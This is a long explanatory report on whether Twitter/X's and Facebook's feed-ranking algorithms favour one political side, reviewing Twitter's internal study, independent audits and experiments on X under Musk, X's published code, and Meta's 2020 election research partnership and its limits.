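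In an interview for Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, Jutta Williams, a product lead on Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, said that the weights in the algorithm might be part of the cause but that the skew "wasn't intended to be a consequence of political affiliation". Her statement is weak evidence, since an employee might not know about a secret instruction or might not admit to one. But it is plausible, because the skew appeared in six countries with different parties, issues and governments, which looks more like a general side effect of ranking than a plan to help particular politicians.

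### What outsiders could check

Huszár and colleagues disclosed that five of the six authors were or had been Twitter employees, the sixth was a paid consultant, and three had a financial interest in the company. They wrote that they had worked with considerable independence and had recorded their hypotheses in advance, but they did not make that record public. Twitter's policy, legal, investor relations and communications teams had to approve the paper, and the company could have blocked its publication.

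The authors say they changed the research in response to colleagues outside their team. The policy team encouraged them to study more countries, and several teams questioned their reliance on a single set of media ratings. Both changes improved the study. Readers still have to trust the authors' account, and the result partly suited Twitter because it gave the company an answer to conservatives who said its algorithm was silencing them.

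The underlying data would have been a better safeguard, but Twitter shared only aggregated figures, on request and under its own terms. Researchers could obtain the following:

- **Parties:** amplification values for repeated random samples of each party's politicians, but not the number of people reached.
- **News:** the number of people in each group who saw links from each of the top 150 outlets on each day.
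- **Labels:** the list of legislators' accounts with their parties, and the rules for recognising links to each news outlet.

With these files, outsiders could redraw the main charts and check whether the researchers had assigned politicians to the correct parties. They could not check the result for individual politicians, test whether a party was close to the ceiling, or compare left-wing users with right-wing ones. They also could not confirm that the original counts were accurate.

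Twitter acknowledged in *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* that the aggregated data had limited other researchers' ability to replicate the findings. The company planned to work with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for analysing data without revealing personal information. Outsiders would first repeat the analysis on synthetic data, which imitates real records, and Twitter hoped to give them protected access to the real data later.

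In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off the ethics team that had promised the data and an explanation of the skew. Gizmodo found posts from about half a dozen members who had lost their jobs, including the team's leader, Rumman Chowdhury. The technical approach was workable. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* describes a later project in which outside researchers used this kind of software to audit recommendations at LinkedIn and Dailymotion.

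### Later explanations

One early suggestion was that Twitter amplified conservative politicians because users were mocking them. Twitter users say a post has been "ratioed" when it attracts far more replies and quotations than plain reposts, which usually means people dislike it. *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, calculated how often this happened to members of Congress. It happened most often to Kyrsten Sinema and Joe Manchin, two Democrats who had often blocked their own party's plans, and the next 18 members were all Republicans. An algorithm that promotes posts with many replies might count hostile replies as a sign of interest.

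The NYU researchers said they had not proved this explanation, and it fits poorly with one of Twitter's own results. If individual Republicans gained reach because people mocked them, the algorithm should have amplified them more than individual Democrats, but Huszár and colleagues found no significant difference.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti showed that a skew can also arise from users' tastes. They trained a model on data from volunteers to predict which posts a person would like or repost, then used it to simulate timelines for 6,363 French Twitter accounts. The simulated algorithm ranked posts only by the predicted chance of a like or repost, yet it showed posts by far-right members of parliament 69.6% more often than a chronological feed did.

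Separating the users by political leaning changed the results. Far-left users saw 42.2% more posts from Communist members and 30.8% fewer from members of President Macron's centrist party. The algorithm mostly gave people more of what they already agreed with. One exception was that far-left users also saw more of some far-right politicians, apparently because both groups were hostile to elites.

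This simulation shows that engagement ranking can produce a right-wing skew without a hidden agenda, but not that this happened on Twitter in 2020. The simulated algorithm was much simpler than Twitter's, and it strongly favoured the far right, whereas Twitter's study found that far-right parties generally gained less than mainstream ones.

Another possibility is that engagement ranking rewards hostility, and that one side posts more of it. The preregistered experiment in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* tested the first part without Twitter's help. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts from each person's ranked timeline and the first ten from a chronological one. They then showed each user both sets in random order and asked about each post.

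Among political posts, 46% of those in the ranked timeline expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 38% in the chronological one. Anger appeared in 62% of the ranked political posts and 52% of the chronological ones. The ranked posts made both left-leaning and right-leaning users feel worse about their political opponents. Users also said they preferred the political posts in the chronological timeline to those the algorithm had chosen.

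Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, used the same data to test the second half. The original sample leaned heavily left, so they matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. They classified accounts as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral based on which participants followed them, then counted how many more or fewer participants saw each account in the ranked timeline. Right-leaning accounts gained the most visibility, as they had in Twitter's study. They appeared more often than follow lists would predict, even in Democrats' timelines.

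The researchers then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant. The regression covered 2,667 accounts and included their political leaning, how often they posted political or "agitating" content (posts that stir up conflict), and whether Musk had replied to or reposted them since buying Twitter. Accounts gained visibility if they posted more agitating content or had received Musk's attention. On average, 30% of a right-leaning account's posts were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. Once the regression accounted for agitating content, Musk's attention and other characteristics, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones.

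So agitation and Musk's attention explain the right's gains better than political stance does, but they do not explain the whole gap, because left-leaning accounts still lost visibility compared with neutral ones after the same adjustments. The measure of agitation is also imperfect, since a language model labelled the posts from their text alone and the researchers checked it against only 200 posts that one of them had labelled. They acknowledge that their results are not necessarily causal, as they did not randomly assign what accounts posted or whom Musk answered.

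Adjusting for Musk's attention also makes intent harder to infer. Musk had interacted with about 17% of the right-leaning accounts and 4% of the left-leaning ones. If he had secretly arranged for Twitter to promote accounts he liked, the regression would attribute the benefit to his attention and could still find no effect of being right-leaning. The same pattern could appear without such an arrangement, either because a reply from the platform's most prominent user brings an account new readers or because Musk mostly replied to accounts the algorithm had already shown him.

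Musk did not yet own Twitter in 2020, so his ownership cannot explain that year's skew. Agitating content could have contributed then too, but outsiders cannot check this with the aggregated files that Twitter shared, because they contain neither the politicians' posts nor each politician's reach.

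## X under Elon Musk: independent experiments and opposite accusations

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, renamed it X the following year and endorsed Donald Trump for president in July 2024. His politics are public, so people who distrust X usually suspect that its algorithm favours Republicans and Musk's own posts because he wants it to. Some conservatives believe the opposite. In August 2025 the Media Research Center, a conservative group critical of the media and large technology companies, accused X of boosting Democrats in Congress.

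These accusations are specific enough to test. If Musk biased the algorithm, the bias should have grown after he took over, or jumped when he began supporting Trump. Several research teams have measured X's feed since the takeover without the company's cooperation.

### Musk's first month

The earliest of these audits ran from 2 to 25 November 2022, around the midterm elections. For *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter’s Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2026), Duskin, Schafer and colleagues created 20 sock puppets, each of which began by following one of ten Senate candidates, five from each party. Over the next weeks, the puppets followed more accounts, either ones their existing contacts had retweeted or ones Twitter suggested. Twitter restricted two puppets, which left 18. They never liked or posted anything. Twice a day, a script recorded the first 50 posts in each puppet's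 ranked feed and the first 50 in its chronological feed.

The researchers scored these posts' authors from −1 (mostly retweets influential left-leaning accounts) to 1 (mostly retweets right-leaning ones). Ranking moved the average author's score about 0.12 points to the right. The accounts a puppet followed had a far larger effect. Puppets that followed mostly right-leaning accounts saw authors about 1.5 points further right than puppets that followed mostly left-leaning ones.

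For the left-leaning puppets, this shift may reflect a less political feed rather than an algorithm that favoured the right. Ranking cut the share of election posts in their feeds from about 31% to 25%, and authors who stay out of politics score close to zero, so a less political feed looks less left-wing. This doesn't explain the results for the right-leaning puppets, because ranking moved their feeds further from the centre. It also doubled the share of their sessions that contained false or unsupported election rumours, from 14% to 28%.

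Duskin and colleagues present their results as a baseline from before the major changes at Twitter, but Musk already owned the company, and the day before the midterms he publicly recommended voting for a Republican Congress. Twitter's internal study had found a tilt in the same direction in 2020, so the audit gives little reason to think that Musk caused the tilt it found.

### A field experiment on real users

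Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used real people to test whether the feed changes anyone's mind, which sock puppets cannot show. They ran the experiment in the summer of 2023 and did not need X's permission, because every user could already choose between a ranked tab, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the tabs, and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

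Before the experiment, 3,759 participants had been using the ranked feed and 1,206 had been using the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching in each direction by comparing the people in each group who switched feeds with those who stayed.

| Political view | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to ranked feed | Effect of switching ranking on | Effect of switching ranking off |
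|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration | 38% | 43% | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Did not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | 33% | 41% | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |

All three effects of switching ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

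The size of the effects of switching ranking on is uncertain because the estimates rest on the smaller group. The effect on priorities could plausibly be anything from 0.7 to 8.7 points. With so many survey questions, a few could also have produced significant results by chance, so the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That shift is small, but if ranking had no effect, one this large would occur by chance only about four times in a thousand. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, although the sample was too small to be sure.

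### Why switching the algorithm off changed nothing

To find out what caused the shift, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds. Ranking increased the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points and that of liberal posts by 1.0 point. Posts from political activists rose from about 22% of the feed to 27%, while posts from news organisations fell from 27% to 11%.

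The ranked feed also changed whom people followed. Those who switched to it were 3.7 points more likely to follow conservative accounts than those who stayed on the chronological feed, and the increase was clearest for conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from everyone the user follows, so someone who starts following an activist through the ranked feed and then switches ranking off will keep seeing that activist's posts. This could explain why people who left the ranked feed did not change their views, and why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes.

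The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence that attitudes changed. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed shared their account names, which the researchers needed to check whom they followed, so a gap of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people. The researchers also did not switch the algorithm on and later off for the same users. They inferred that follows last because members of the other group kept following much the same accounts after leaving the ranked feed.

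The two groups may also differ in ways that affect the results. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were on average older and better educated than the others. Adjusting for such characteristics did not remove the difference in results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out a difference in personality, such as a stronger desire for control, that might affect how people react to new content.

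### What the timing implies about Musk

The experiment ended about ten months before Musk endorsed Trump, so X cannot have introduced the tilt in response to the endorsement or anything after it. Musk could still have strengthened an older tilt after buying the company, and his recommendation in the midterms shows he had a political preference well before July 2024.

Walter Quattrociocchi, an outside computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests a less sinister cause. He reads the change in attitudes as a possible by-product of a system that optimises for attention, in a place and period where the most engaging political content happened to be conservative. The recorded feeds are consistent with this, since posts in the ranked feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared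 with 2,800 in the chronological one. But the difference is partly a result of ranking, because posts that X shows to more people collect more likes.

Musk often attacks the established press, but the loss of news posts may not be his doing. Duskin and colleagues found a similar pattern in his first month, before he had made most of his changes. Their puppet accounts saw about 21 links to outside websites per 100 posts in the chronological feeds and fewer than 4 in the ranked ones. Audits published in 2021, before he bought the platform, had also found that ranking reduced links. Any owner who wants people to keep scrolling has a commercial reason to hide links.

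A conservative tilt in 2023 is therefore likely whether or not Musk arranged it, so it is weak evidence about his intentions. A larger tilt than under the previous owners would be more informative, but the published figures can't establish one because they use measures that can't be converted into one another. Twitter's researchers measured how many people each party reached, Duskin and colleagues scored authors, and Gauthier and colleagues counted posts.

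### After the endorsement

X's ranked feed still tilted right after Musk had campaigned for Trump. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Duskin and colleagues ran 1,120 AI-operated accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. Left-leaning posts gained no significant amplification overall, and right-leaning accounts saw fewer of them. Duskin and colleagues also cite an audit from the 2024 campaign by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, which found that X's recommendations to accounts that followed nobody skewed right.

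This looks more one-sided than the 2023 result, in which liberal posts also gained slightly. But the 2023 participants were real people with established accounts, while the 2024 accounts were new and artificial. The 2024 experiment also came just after Republicans had won the presidency, when their supporters had plenty to celebrate and share.

A record of one account's reach over time avoids some of these problems, because a sudden intervention should appear as a jump. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic looked for one in *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X* (2024). They tracked views, likes and reposts for Musk and other prominent accounts, then used a statistical method to estimate when the pattern changed. The method placed the change in mid-July 2024, around the time of Musk's endorsement. Engagement rose for the other accounts too, but more for Musk,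 whose posts gained 138% in views and 238% in reposts.

The timing fits the accusation, but it also has an innocent explanation. Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July, shortly after a gunman shot at Trump during a rally. Interest in American politics surged, and Musk became a major figure in the campaign. Comparing his account with others controls for the general surge but not for the extra interest in him. If more people wanted to read and share his posts, engagement ranking would have spread them further without any special instruction. The jump in views would have been much harder to explain this way if users had responded just as before, but reposts of his posts rose even faster than views.

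Graham and Andrejevic's second comparison comes closer to that pattern. After the same date, Republican-leaning accounts gained more views than Democratic-leaning ones, without a matching advantage in likes or reposts. X may have been showing Republican posts to more people regardless of their response. Alternatively, many people who did not support Trump may have been reading about him that month, adding views but few likes. The analysis covered a limited set of accounts, so a few unusual ones could have influenced the result.

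X's records of changes to the ranking system in July 2024 would probably settle the matter. Suspicion about Musk's own reach is reasonable given an earlier incident. In February 2023 Platformer reported, citing insiders, that engineers had multiplied the ranking score of Musk's posts by 1,000 after one of his posts about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than President Biden's. If the report is accurate, Musk used the algorithm for his own benefit, though to gain attention and not to help a party. Those insiders revealed more about purpose than any audit of outputs had.

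### Angry replies

Researchers use *value misalignment* to mean that a feed promotes values its user does not hold. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. Participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, security and caring for others, and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. A language model then identified the values each post expressed.

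The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with the order in which the algorithm amplified them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical, and −1 that one reversed the other. People mostly followed accounts that shared their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the algorithm tended to amplify posts expressing values that users cared less about (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, the correlation for amplification was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans.

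Epstein and colleagues think that replies may explain this. People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but Democrats, on average, replied to posts that clashed with theirs. The code Twitter published in 2023 weighted replies far more heavily than likes. If a Democrat argues with a conservative post, the algorithm may therefore show them more posts like it, which may provoke more replies.

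The study does not establish that this loop exists. The researchers did not change anyone's replies or the weight that X gave them, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Their data on replies are also sparse. They recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. The party gap could also arise without any loop. The algorithm amplified posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and demoted posts about caring and concern for all people. If Republicans rank the first set higher than Democrats do, an algorithm that treated everyone identically would still suit Republicans better.

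Epstein told 404 Media that X might simply contain more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be more inclined to answer posts they disagree with, but said he did not want to speculate (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). He also said the research was not meant to assign blame, in an article from Stanford HAI, the university institute that partly funded the work (*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026).

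X did not respond to 404 Media, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied in a post. He confirmed that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry, and wrote that "we were aware that angry replies were causing people to see more". Bier said that in July 2026 the company gave predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend, and that ragebait fell by a factor of about ten. He published no data with this figure.

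Bier's admission is stronger evidence for the reply explanation than the roughly 65 recorded replies. It also makes it harder to separate an intended effect from an accident, because X's staff knew that the system was feeding people posts that angered them and left it that way for some time. They tolerated a harmful side effect, perhaps because it kept people active, but this does not show that they wanted to help Republicans.

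### What the published code reveals

The weight on replies is a good example of what outsiders can learn from published code. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) goes as far as to say the March 2023 release made X's ranking system publicly auditable. Researchers did learn from the release which actions counted and by how much, which gave them a specific mechanism to test. Without it, Epstein and colleagues would still have found a mismatch between feeds and values, but they would have had less reason to look at replies.

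The first release also contained labels that recorded whether a post's author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Many readers took these as proof of favouritism. The company's engineers said they used the labels only to monitor the effects of changes, and the company soon deleted them. Either account could be true, since such labels would be useful both for helping one party and for checking that an update had not hurt either. The code showed that the labels existed but not what anybody did with the resulting statistics.

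Three omissions from the releases matter most for a political accusation:

- **Trained models:** The predictions that the weights apply to come from a model whose behaviour depends on its training. Suppose this model predicts a 3% chance of a reply to one party's post and a 1% chance for the other's. With the 2023 weight of 27 for a reply, the first post gains 0.81 points and the second 0.27, although the weight is the same for both parties.
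- **Data:** The result also depends on who follows whom, what people post and how they have responded before. Duskin and colleagues argue for this reason that source code cannot replace an audit of the live system.
- **Live settings:** The company can change a weight at any time. Epstein and colleagues had to rely on a figure from 2023 to interpret feeds from the autumn of 2024, and outsiders learned of the July 2026 change from Bier's post the following month.

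Published code could expose a crude bias, such as a line that raises the score of every Republican politician, if X left that line in. Failing to find such a line proves little, because X chooses what to release and outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the released version. To rule out a hidden boost, an auditor would need to compare the release with the live system and inspect a dated record of every change to the settings.

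### The claim that X favours Democrats

In *Can't Blame Jack Dorsey This Time*, Schneider (2025) and two colleagues make the opposite accusation on behalf of the Media Research Center. They argue that nearly three years after Musk's purchase, X boosts left-wing voices at the expense of right-wing ones, including the accounts of members of Congress. They blame Musk himself, who they say can no longer hide behind Dorsey, Twitter's former chief executive, or the "radical programmers" who stayed on after the sale.

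For most of those three years, Musk had no obvious motive to help Democrats. If employees had secretly arranged the skew, they would have had to hide it from him as well as from users. Musk dismissed most of Twitter's staff, has access to the complete code and logs, and would have had good reason to expose such a scheme. If there is a skew toward Democrats, it is more likely to be an unplanned side effect of ranking than something Musk or his employees arranged.

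Whether there is a skew toward Democrats in Congress is a separate question from what causes it. Such a skew could exist even if the experiments are right, because members of Congress write only a tiny share of the posts on X, whereas Gauthier and colleagues counted everything in people's feeds and found gains for activists. Even among politicians, results depend on the measure. Twitter's internal study found an advantage for Republicans as a group but no significant advantage for individual Republicans.

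The choice of baseline can also reverse the result. In the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded, about 33% of ranked posts were liberal and 17% were conservative. The chronological feeds contained 32% liberal and 15% conservative posts, so the imbalance came mostly from the accounts that people followed, and ranking slightly reduced it. The sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Without the chronological baseline, the ranked figures could be misread as evidence that X favoured liberals by two to one. Any comparison of views or likes between the parties has the same weakness unless it includes an estimate of what each party would have received without ranking.

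Finally, the claim dates from August 2025, while the experiments and audits cover 2022 to 2024. X may have changed its algorithm in between. Democrats had also become the opposition, and an opposition's attacks on the government may draw more attention. Musk had fallen out publicly with Trump in June 2025, so someone who believes in Musk's influence could explain a skew in either direction, as a favour to Trump in 2024 or as revenge in 2025. The direction alone is therefore not a good basis for inferring his aims.

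Outsiders could test the claim about Congress without X's help. They could ask a balanced panel of users to install a browser extension like the one in the 2023 experiment, then count how often members of each party appeared in the ranked and chronological feeds. If ranking raised Republicans' share, X would not be boosting congressional Democrats for those users during that period, however many views the Democrats received.

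## Facebook's 2020 election experiments: access by permission

During the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook's owner, now called Meta, let 17 academics help design experiments on its users, whereas the researchers who studied X had to work without that company's cooperation. Together with Meta's staff, the academics changed the feeds of tens of thousands of people on Facebook and Instagram, which no outsider could have done alone. The first four papers appeared in Science and Nature in July 2023.

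These experiments did not test for secret party favouritism, but they bear on the suspicion that Facebook's algorithm divides people because anger keeps them on the site. Frances Haugen, a former employee turned whistleblower, has argued that the algorithm promotes hateful, divisive and false posts to the top of people's feeds (Stars and Stripes, 2023). If so, switching the algorithm off should change what people see, and it might make them less hostile to the other party.

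### How the partnership worked

In early 2020 Meta's researchers approached Social Science One, an organisation that helps academics obtain data from platforms. Two of its committee chairs, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the academic team and recruited most of its other members from the same committees. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta and the academics divided the work. Both groups designed the studies together. Meta recorded what participants saw and did, and its staff wrote the code that turned these records into tables for analysis. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys. The academics checked Meta's code, watched analyses over shared screens and repeated some of them on data without identifying details, but they never had users' raw records on their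 own computers.

The team adopted several rules to limit Meta's influence:

- Meta covered the costs of the research but paid the academics nothing for taking part. Nine of the 17 did declare other research grants from the company, and one owned its shares.
- The researchers registered their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.
- Academic lead authors had the final say on each paper. Meta could reject a proposed study for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Before publication, it could request changes only to protect confidential or personal information or to meet its legal obligations.
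- Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison whom Meta did not employ, observed the project and was free to publish his assessment.

These safeguards were stronger than those in Twitter's study of its own algorithm. The researchers in that study needed approval from the company's communications team and did not publish their recorded hypotheses.

### Switching the algorithm off

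In the experiment that drew the most criticism, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to either the usual ranked feed or a chronological one. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so it covered the election on 3 November and the following weeks, when Donald Trump disputed the result.

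The participants had accepted an invitation at the top of their feeds. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that in a parallel experiment, only 1.3% of those who saw such an invitation agreed to take part. The volunteers were also unusually heavy users, although the researchers weighted the results to make them more representative. The academics' own summary, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), published by CSMaP, the New York University centre that Tucker co-directs, reports that participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Switching to the chronological feed therefore cut participants' time on the platform by about a fifth.

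It also changed what they saw on Facebook. The chronological figures in this table follow from the percentage changes that CSMaP reports.

| Type of content | Share of ranked feed | Share of chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Posts with uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Facebook's ranked feed contained more uncivil content, as Haugen's account would predict, but less political content and less content from untrustworthy sources. On Instagram, turning ranking off increased political and untrustworthy content by smaller percentages and did not reduce uncivil content.

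The researchers had expected the chronological feed to reduce polarization. They found no significant change in how far apart people were on political issues, how much they disliked the other party, how much they knew about politics or how likely they were to vote.

This result is weak evidence about the effects of years of ranking. The experiment lasted only three months, during a presidential campaign, when people may be especially hard to persuade. Participants with a chronological feed also had friends whose feeds were still ranked, so the algorithm continued to influence which posts reached them. The later experiment on X also found that switching an algorithm on can change people's views even when switching it off does not. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more broadly that randomized trials suit outcomes for separate individuals but are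 a poor way to study society-wide outcomes such as polarization.

Other experiments in the project also found little effect on attitudes. Removing reshared posts did not measurably reduce polarization, and neither did showing people about a third less content from politically like-minded sources. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* found that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on either party's supporters.

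One result came closer to statistical significance. When the researchers had people deactivate Facebook for six weeks, self-reported votes for Trump fell by an estimated 0.026 units (plausible range 0.005 to 0.046). The effect was not significant after they adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested. Even a clear effect would not have shown that the algorithm favoured Trump, because people who leave Facebook also lose their friends' posts, their groups and the advertisements.

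### The system changed during the test

Around the election, Facebook introduced emergency measures, which staff called "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In September 2024, Science published a letter arguing that these measures had altered the feed experiment while it was running.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, count 63 such changes, none of which the 2023 paper had reported. The changes mattered because Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with the ranked one. If Facebook had temporarily cleaned up the ranked feed, the experiment would have made ordinary ranking look better than it was.

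To see whether this had happened, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of how often people viewed links to news sites. They classified more than a thousand news sources by reliability and followed them for about a year. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of views was around 24% lower than in the rest of the year. The experiment had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so the emergency measures could account for a considerable part of that gap.

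For a rough estimate, suppose the measures lowered the amount of untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment. Without them, the ranked feed would have contained about 3.4% instead of 2.6%. The chronological feed contained 4.4%, so ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by about 1.0 percentage point instead of the 1.8 in the published result.

The true correction could be larger or smaller. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to unreliable news sites, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from accounts with repeated reports against them. The experiment also began almost six weeks before the drop in the news data. Nobody randomly assigned the emergency measures, so something else may have caused part of that drop.

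Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. The caveat is fair but omits that the system changed during the experiment. In December 2024, González-Bailón and colleagues, a group that included Guess and many of the same researchers, published a fuller account of the period. They wrote that, as far as they could tell, Facebook's policies for ranking the feed had not significantly changed during the election. In their view, the emergency measures were mostly temporary content moderation decisions that Facebook applied on top of its normal ranking. They also cited a study by Jack Bandy and Nicholas Diakopoulos, which found that one measure intended to promote credible news sources had minimal effects.

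Other findings in the same paper support the critics. The number of widely shared posts that fact-checkers had rated false fell by about 90% between 1 July and 1 December, compared with about 30% for all widely shared posts. González-Bailón and colleagues date the first period of intense intervention to 9 October through 10 December, which covers about nine of the feed experiment's thirteen weeks. But if Facebook had already intervened in October, Bagchi and colleagues were partly comparing one set of emergency measures with another, and their 24% figure may be too low.

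The academics could not resolve this because Meta did not give them the additional details they requested about the measures. They had to reconstruct the timeline from leaks, journalism and other public sources. One of them, David Lazer, told Northeastern Global News that Facebook had "pressed many buttons" and that "we can't really say which one of them mattered".

The randomized comparison is still valid for the system people used at the time. Both groups were on Facebook during the same weeks, so the difference between them shows the ranked feed's average effect in that period. The letter shows that this system may have been unusual, so it is unsafe to conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. The letter does not show that ordinary ranking spreads more misinformation than a chronological feed.

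The letter is a weaker objection to the finding on attitudes. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment from the partnership, which reduced content from untrustworthy sources by about 70%. The cut had no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content. A somewhat larger gap in untrustworthy content therefore probably wouldn't have changed the feed experiment's result. But this experiment also took place during the 2020 election, when the emergency measures may have left less harmful content to remove.

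In *Context matters in social media*, an editorial published alongside the letter, Science editors Thorp and Vinson (2024) called the research complicated and said it needed more attention. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editorial raised the possibility that Meta's emergency efforts had swayed the paper's conclusions.

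### What stayed under Meta's control

Wagner had access to the team's emails, drafts and planning documents, and spent more than 500 hours in its meetings. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for later ones because the academics had "independence by permission". He explains these conclusions in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023).

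His trust rests on what he saw in those meetings. The academics argued with Meta's researchers about methods, sometimes accepted their advice and sometimes rejected it, and made the final decisions themselves. He noticed no reluctance from Meta's researchers to share their expertise on methods, but he did see possible holding back on access to data.

One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta said no. After Science had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said the company could have provided network data, since another team in the project was using a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably would not volunteer anything. Outsiders who do not know what data a company records may therefore never ask for the data they need.

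Meta also limited which experiments were possible. The academics could switch ranking off or remove certain posts, but they could not invent a new kind of feed and test whether it reduced polarization. Such an experiment might have shown that Meta had a less divisive alternative and was not using it. That finding would be more relevant to Haugen's accusation than a comparison with a chronological feed.

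The order of the papers also suited Meta. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the experiments to find the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing the papers on the experiments first. They may have wanted the first headlines to report null results, but experiments were also quicker to analyse and more likely to interest a leading journal, and the academics agreed to the order. Wagner says the evidence is consistent with either explanation.

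### Two accounts of the same results

Meta and the academics described the first papers differently. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the papers added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization or have meaningful effects on political attitudes. The academics' summary began with the finding that algorithms are "extremely influential" in what people see. Stroud and Tucker said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that the experiments may have been too short, that social media may have been around too long for a brief change to matter, or that people also get information elsewhere.

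The word "alone" makes Clegg's claim easy to defend, because hardly anyone believes that Facebook is the only cause of political division. Wagner told Hendrix that parts of the statement went beyond the evidence, and Science also objected to Clegg's interpretation. Clegg also wrote that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout", which is hard to reconcile with Meta's control over the raw data and the choice of experiments.

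Meta could not change the papers, but it could still give the public its own interpretation of them. It had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, and held it back only after Stroud and Tucker objected. Someone who read only the headlines might have concluded that independent researchers had cleared Facebook. Stars and Stripes quotes Wagner as calling this reading "a little too buttoned up" and describing the studies as good evidence that "there is not just one problem that is easy to solve".

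### How long such results last

The political scientist Kevin Munger thinks that even excellent experiments of this kind become outdated too quickly. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger (2024) calls the project the pinnacle of social science research on social media but argues that it shows the limits of such research as a guide to regulation. Scientists normally check whether a finding still holds by repeating the study. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger explains that nobody can do that here, because Meta is unlikely to agree to another such project and the platforms have changed. Instagram, for example, moved to a much more algorithmic feed after the experiment to compete with TikTok.

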